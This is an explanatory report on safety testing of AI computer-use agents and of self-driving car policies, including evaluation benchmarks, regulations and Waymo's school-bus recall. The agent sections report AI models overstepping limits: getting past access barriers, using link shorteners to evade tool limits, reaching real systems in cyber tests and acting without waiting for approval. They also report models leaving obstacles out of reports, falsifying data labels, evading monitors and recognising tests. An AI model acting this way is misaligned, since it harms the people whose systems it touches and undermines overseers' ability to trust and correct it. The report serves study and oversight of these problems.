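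Older figures, which VentureBeat took from a system card Anthropic published in February 2026, suggest that vulnerability varies a lot between scenarios. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, at least one would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have resisted repeated attacks. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

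An earlier benchmark, RedTeamCUA (2025), connected a virtual desktop to imitation websites so that an attack could start on a web page and cause harm on the computer. Attacks succeeded in 42.9% of cases against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. Both figures are now out of date, and they can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5% because the attacks and numbers of attempts were different.

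### Finding changes nobody asked for

MobileGym, the imitation phone described earlier, finds unrequested changes by comparing its record of the phone's state before the task (s₀) and after it (s_T). If D is the set of differences between the two and E is the set of changes that the task calls for, the unrequested changes are

U = D(s₀, s_T) − E,

meaning every difference that is not in E. Suppose the task is to send an address to one friend, and the agent sends it to that friend and also to a group chat. A check for the requested message would pass. The comparison also finds the second message, even if it never appears in a screenshot that a judge sees.

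The table shows five of the nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested, including those with the lowest and highest rates of unrequested changes.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Runs with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 14.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 7.6% |

More capable agents did not reliably make fewer unrequested changes. Qwen3.6-Plus completed three times as many tasks as GUI-Owl but made such changes about as often. These rates may make weak agents look safer than they are, because an agent stuck on the wrong page has fewer chances to change anything.

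An agent that makes unrequested changes in 5% of tasks will do so in about 50 of every 1,000. If the tasks are independent, the number will usually fall between 36 and 64, and someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a week will have a 64% chance of at least one unrequested change in any given week.

A success score doesn't show whether an agent made unrequested changes, because it counts only the requested result. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks and makes unrequested changes in 50. Its score is 90% whether those 50 are among the failed tasks or the completed ones. It is worse for the user if all 50 are among the completed ones, because the user then gets 850 clean results instead of 900 and has less reason to check the other 50, which seem to have worked.

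The 5% also counts every change equally, from starring an email to transferring money to the wrong person, so a tester has to sort the changes by severity before deciding whether a rate is acceptable. If the list of expected changes is too short, the test flags harmless side effects of the task, and if it is too long, the test misses real damage. Because the test compares only the states before and after the task, it could also miss a setting that the agent switched off and then on again.

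This kind of comparison is practical only in a synthetic environment, because a live service's balances and orders are on the company's servers, where a tester can't read them.

### Asking before consequential steps

OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. To test it, OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software. The tasks contained traps such as ambiguous instructions and similarly named files, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused an unwanted outcome, with and without the policy.

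| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about 80%. It helped Astra much less, probably because Astra's training had already taught it much of the same caution. It also had no measurable effect on Astra's data disclosures. An agent can easily recognise that it should ask before making a payment, but it may not realise there is anything to ask about when it attaches the wrong file to a routine email.

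The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often Astra causes trouble in ordinary use. The zeros are also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks.

Without such a policy, capable agents seem to carry out high-risk tasks when asked. Wu and colleagues gave agents 14 such tasks, including payments, large transfers and closing an account. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 64.3% of the payment tasks and 71.4% of the others, and the team found no run in which an agent explicitly refused. Carrying out these actions isn't necessarily wrong, since the user had asked for them, but most people would want an agent on a real phone to check the amount and recipient before sending money.

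Asking for permission is also useless if the agent doesn't wait for an answer. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had identified the replies as automated. A confirmation test should therefore include runs in which nobody answers and runs in which the answer is no.

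None of these figures measures how often an agent asks for approval unnecessarily. If it asks 30 times a day, its user may start to approve everything without reading.

### Reporting truthfully

One of OpenAI's tests for truthful reporting gives the model a question that normally requires a web search, then makes the search tool unavailable. The model passes if its final message says that it couldn't search. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a similar test on coding tasks, Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often. Without the underlying rates, users can't tell from these ratios how often to expect a false report. A tenfold improvement could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

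The next version did not continue this improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a test called Blocker Deception. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent might say that it has updated the accounts without mentioning that a file was missing. Every statement in such a report can be true, so a test that looks only for false claims would miss the problem. False claims of success, which MobileGym counts, are easier to find because a program can compare each claim with the state of the phone.

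### When an agent recognises the test

Synthetic websites are safe to test on, but an agent may notice that they aren't real. If it behaves more carefully as a result, the test will overestimate how safe the agent is.

In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. All the tests were variations on three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise them even when it didn't say so. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation.

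Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% when it was set to reason for as long as possible. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But because Astra mentioned being evaluated so often and the testing period was short, Apollo does not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

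GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that similar test scores therefore mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests are becoming more misleading. That is plausible, but a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. To check whether the suspicion affects behaviour, OpenAI looks for cases in which the model's written reasoning links its good behaviour to the test. This can't detect a model that recognises the test but doesn't write that down.

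Believing that an environment is simulated can also make an agent more reckless. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Another company ran the test environment and had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had been told their surroundings were simulated. They may have explained away evidence to the contrary. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website. An agent trained mostly in synthetic applications might similarly mistake a real bank's website for a practice site, although nobody has shown that this happens.

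### When a test harms a real website

Live websites have the advertisements, verification checks and changing pages that imitations lack, but their owners haven't agreed to take part in an experiment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour that the company had found in tests and in its own daily use of Claude:

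- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It informed each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

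The report counts kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often Claude did any of this. Three of the four kinds involve getting past a technical barrier or limit, and OpenAI has measured a similar tendency. Its test starts just after a model meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" message in a workplace application. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but the results suggest that this kind of persistence is common. Training may encourage it, because giving an agent more reward for finishing a task can also reinforce trying other routes, and only some of those routes are acceptable.

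Suspending live access protects other people's websites, but a developer that tests only on synthetic sites will learn less about how its agent handles the conditions those sites reproduce worst, such as a real login page or a form that a person will read.

### Replaying real tasks

OpenAI has tested new models on real tasks with simulated tools. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had the new model continue from there. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the new model's actions could not affect a real system. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

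To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The 9.6% rate is still well below the rates Apollo found. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated recognition of a test doesn't explain the improvement.

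This method suits coding because most tool responses are text. For an agent that works through screenshots, the simulator would have to draw every new screen correctly, and generated screens still don't show typed text and saved files consistently.

### Stating the limits and sealing the environment

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow stricter rules. Before a test, they should confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that can't succeed legitimately tends to look for other ways to succeed. They should also have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should stop any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

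Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false, and an agent that notices may doubt everything else it has been told.

Stating limits explicitly can greatly reduce an agent's harmful actions. The UK institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. This is a good reason to state limits in every test prompt, but doing so also makes the test easier. Few users who ask an agent to book a hotel will list the things it mustn't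 do, so a release test should include tasks with no stated limits, run where the agent can't reach real systems.

### Safeguards that remain after testing

Tests cannot rule out failure, so developers add safeguards to the released agent. One is to have the agent ask for confirmation before some actions, which gives the user a chance to stop a mistake. In an example from *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the agent notices a message about a cancelled flight and looks for alternatives on its own, but asks the user before it rebooks. Confirmation matters more for the booking because it costs money and is harder to abandon than a search.

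Restricting what an agent can reach works even when the agent has been fooled. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes Lockdown Mode, which limits or switches off risky features such as web browsing. An agent can't follow instructions on a page it never opens, or send data to a site its software blocks, but it also can't do any task that needs those sites. For the bill example, a sensible restriction might allow only the email account and the bank, although the hostile instructions could still arrive in the email.

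Monitoring uses a second model to watch the agent. Anthropic's version for high-risk tests can block an action before it happens, which matters when the action can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for outside users. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. A monitor that also sees the agent's actions should still detect a large transfer or a deleted folder, but subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work, can look like an honest mistake.

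A limited release lets a developer find problems while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. A few days may be enough to find common faults. But if an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, it must do about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of making that mistake at least once, and somebody then has to notice and report it. Early users are also likely to be companies with technical staff, whose tasks may differ from household ones such as paying a bill.

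### Voluntary tests and legal requirements

Developers choose most of these tests themselves. OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company decides which screen tasks to include, what counts as a failure and how low the failure rate must be before release.

The law requires some testing, but for larger dangers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, for "systemic" risks. The Act doesn't specify an injection test for screen agents or a maximum rate of unrequested changes. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It defines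 such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A payment to the wrong person is far below that threshold, so a developer could probably comply with both laws without measuring how often its agent makes that mistake.

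## Safety tests before a driving policy goes on public roads

Driving policies face more specific safety rules than computer-use agents, because their mistakes can kill people who never agreed to take part. Developers usually test a new policy in simulation, then on a closed track, then on public roads with a safety driver. If the policy does well enough, they start a driverless service in a limited area and keep monitoring the cars.

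| Stage | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of versions of a dangerous event, with nobody at risk | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Closed track | Real sensors, brakes and tyres, in events that staff can repeat | Traffic that nobody scripted |
| Road driving with a safety driver | Ordinary traffic, including events the team didn't think of | Very rare events, and the results of mistakes that the driver corrects |
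| Limited driverless service | How the car copes when nobody on board can take over | Places, weather and hours outside the permitted limits |
| Monitoring | Rare failures and the effects of software updates | Incidents that nobody notices or reports |

Developers also return to earlier stages of testing. For example, after a safety driver takes over, the team can rerun the event in simulation without the takeover to estimate whether the car would have crashed. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated car and traffic.

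A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive. A developer can narrow this domain when the policy lacks a skill. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It had no permanent repair yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, when Waymo cars were at risk of driving into closed motorway construction zones, the company restricted motorway driving while it worked on the software.

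### Supervised and driverless systems

A supervised system such as openpilot relies on its driver to catch mistakes. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, which means they handle all the driving within set limits and must stop safely by themselves if something fails. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gives this definition in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

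A good safety record with a supervising driver is weak evidence of how safely the car would drive alone. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver corrects 99% of these mistakes. The car would then have one uncorrected mistake per million miles with the driver and 100 without.

Tests of a supervised system have to include the driver, for example by checking whether the car detects inattention and whether people can take over in time. Tests of a driverless car have to cover what happens when a camera fails or the car can't determine what to do. The car may request help from a remote operator, whose answers need testing too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, but not to drive the car.

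### Why miles alone are not enough

It might seem simplest to drive until the record speaks for itself. But fatal crashes are so rare that this takes an enormous distance. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Human driving in the US results in about one death per 80 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 3 × 80 million = 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. NHTSA's early estimate of the human rate for 2024 was slightly lower, at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the required distance to 250 million miles.

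Even a policy with half the human death rate could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 240 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 380 million miles.

Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, 240 million miles would take 120 weeks. A developer with 100 test cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would need 46 years. The software also changes in the meantime, and miles driven by an old version don't strictly prove that the new one is safe.

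Less serious crashes are more common, so developers can learn from them sooner. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison of crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with their estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections that injured anyone.

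Differences this large are good evidence that the fleet was safer than average human driving where it operated. However, Waymo employees made the comparison, and the human rate is an estimate that depends on which crashes people report and which roads they use. The comparison also covers several versions of the software, so it doesn't show that the next one will be as safe. By February 2026 the fleet had driven more than three times as far, but even that was less than 240 million miles. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash.

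### What makes simulated results count

Regulators accept simulation as part of the safety evidence because road miles accumulate slowly. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. Its members voted on two nearly identical texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. A car approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

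The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the UN meetings, says both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on a list of driving tests with pass marks. The manufacturer also has to show that its tests are credible, whether it runs them in simulation, on a track or on the road.

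The EU has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that carry people or goods in a defined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated parking. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 added detailed requirements for automated parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. The EU rules call for tests in ordinary scenarios, critical ones such as heavy rain or low sun, and ones in which a component fails.

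In both systems, a manufacturer that wants credit for simulated results has to do four things:

- describe the toolchain, meaning the simulator and the models, data and software around it
- state the range of conditions in which the results are valid, and the known limitations
- compare simulated results with physical tests
- control changes, so that everyone knows which version produced which result.

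Comparing the simulator with the real car matters because a small error can let a policy pass a test that it would fail on the road. Suppose a car brakes from 50 km/h in 14 metres in simulation but needs 15.5 metres in reality. If the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit the pedestrian. The manufacturer could correct the braking model or require the simulated car to stop more than 1.5 metres short.

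The stated range also limits what the manufacturer can prove. A simulator checked only on dry roads may help find problems on ice, but its results there shouldn't count as passes. In June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) listed a proposal to make this explicit in the global technical regulation by requiring manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

Regulators can also run or request tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further testing. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose only scenarios its policy can handle. But regulators will need people who can judge a simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that, in a related effort to bring virtual testing into other vehicle rules, regulators still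 had to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need.

### Can a generative simulator qualify?

These conditions are easier to meet with a hand-programmed simulator, because its engineers can list the equations for braking, test them separately and identify which results depend on them. In a generative simulator, the same network may determine how the road looks, how other cars move and how braking works, and nobody can list all of its errors.

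A generative model can produce a different outcome each time it runs the same scenario because it starts from random noise. Engineers can repeat a run if they record the model version, its settings and the random seed, which is the number that determines the noise. Each run shows only one possible outcome, so a fair test needs many seeds for each scenario.

If the policy avoids a crash in 300 independent simulated runs of a scenario, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate in the simulator is about 1%, by the 3/n rule. The rate on real roads may differ. For example, if the simulator always removes pedestrians who go behind parked vans, another 10,000 seeds won't show how the policy responds when a child steps out from behind one.

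A manufacturer could deal with simulator errors it hasn't listed by treating simulated results as valid only in conditions where they have matched physical tests. If simulated and real braking agree between 20 and 60 km/h on dry roads, for example, simulated passes can count in those conditions, and the paired correction described earlier can adjust the average failure rate. In other conditions, the manufacturer would use the simulator only to find possible scenarios for physical tests.

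Updates to a generative simulator are harder to control than updates to an ordinary one. An engineer who changes the tyre model in an ordinary simulator usually knows which tests to repeat. Retraining a generative model can change anything it generates, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the whole set of comparisons. The manufacturer should also test the policy outside the simulator it was trained in, because the policy may have learned that simulator's faults.

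A generative simulator could probably meet the conditions for a narrow use, such as testing how a driving policy responds to cars that cut in at moderate speeds in good weather. It would be much harder to justify for the strange events that make such simulators attractive, like the elephant from the Waymo World Model, because there may be no physical test to compare the simulated results with.

### One claim in a safety case

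A safety case combines the evidence from all these stages. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, uses this approach and does not set a pass mark for driving.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus switches off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. In the US, drivers generally have to do this because children may be crossing. A simplified safety case might look like this:

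| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Labelled recordings, and track tests in glare and rain | A bus partly hidden by a lorry |
| It stays stopped however long the bus waits | Simulations with many waiting times and traffic patterns, some repeated on a track | Another part of the software tells it to clear the way |
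| Remote staff give correct answers | Timed tests with clear and unclear video | One wrong answer sends the car past the bus |
| An update has not changed this behaviour | The same tests on every release | A new prediction model produces situations the tests don't cover |
| The company will notice failures | Fleet data, traffic citations and reports from schools | A car passes a bus and nobody reports it |

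The claim has several parts, so no single test can support it. A car can score perfectly at recognising buses and still decide to drive on. The table also shows that a safety case can mislead if it overlooks remote staff, because every claim it lists may be true and the car may still pass the bus.

Under EU law, an automated vehicle's overall risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. A car could meet that standard on average and still drive less safely than people do around school buses. The EU therefore also asks manufacturers to show that their vehicles obey traffic rules.

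### The US approach

No US federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. If a defect appears later, NHTSA can investigate and require a recall. Some states, including California, issue permits for driverless cars.

A developer can release a driving policy without first proving to a federal regulator that its simulator is credible. This lets companies improve their software quickly, but federal scrutiny often begins only after something has gone wrong on a public road. To learn of such events, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless or Level 2 systems. In March 2026 it proposed continuing this reporting with fewer requirements.

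The US may adopt some of the UN approach. In January, NHTSA used *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) to request public comments on the draft. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but it can decline if it explains why. Meanwhile, NHTSA is adapting its existing equipment standards to vehicles without human drivers.

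### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo attributes its cars' problem with school buses to a software update in the recall report it submitted to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

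The feature had not caused this behaviour before, which is why a manufacturer needs to repeat tests of the whole car after changing one part of its software. The recall report does not identify the tests Waymo ran on the August release, so there are no grounds for blaming simulation.

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first known incident happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after news coverage of a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

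At two million miles a week, the fleet probably drove about 18 million miles during those two months, or 1.5 million miles per citation. At that rate, a developer would have to drive about 4.5 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one citation. Not every incident led to a citation, so fewer miles might have revealed the problem. Even so, a track or simulation is a much better place to test this behaviour than public roads, because engineers can put a stopped school bus in front of the car every time.

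Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service near schools, but the company declined in December 2025 and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

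A Waymo car and five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. The Waymo car was no worse than the traffic around it, but that hardly makes its behaviour safe. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in a comparison of crash rates.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the correction was much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become rarer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according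 to the website Bot Mutiny (2026).

The later incidents may also have other causes. The November correction stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. In Austin, the car waited until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The car could have passed a test of only the corrected decision and still driven past school buses. A better test would require the car to stay stopped until the stop arm folds in, regardless of what its software predicts or a remote assistant tells it.
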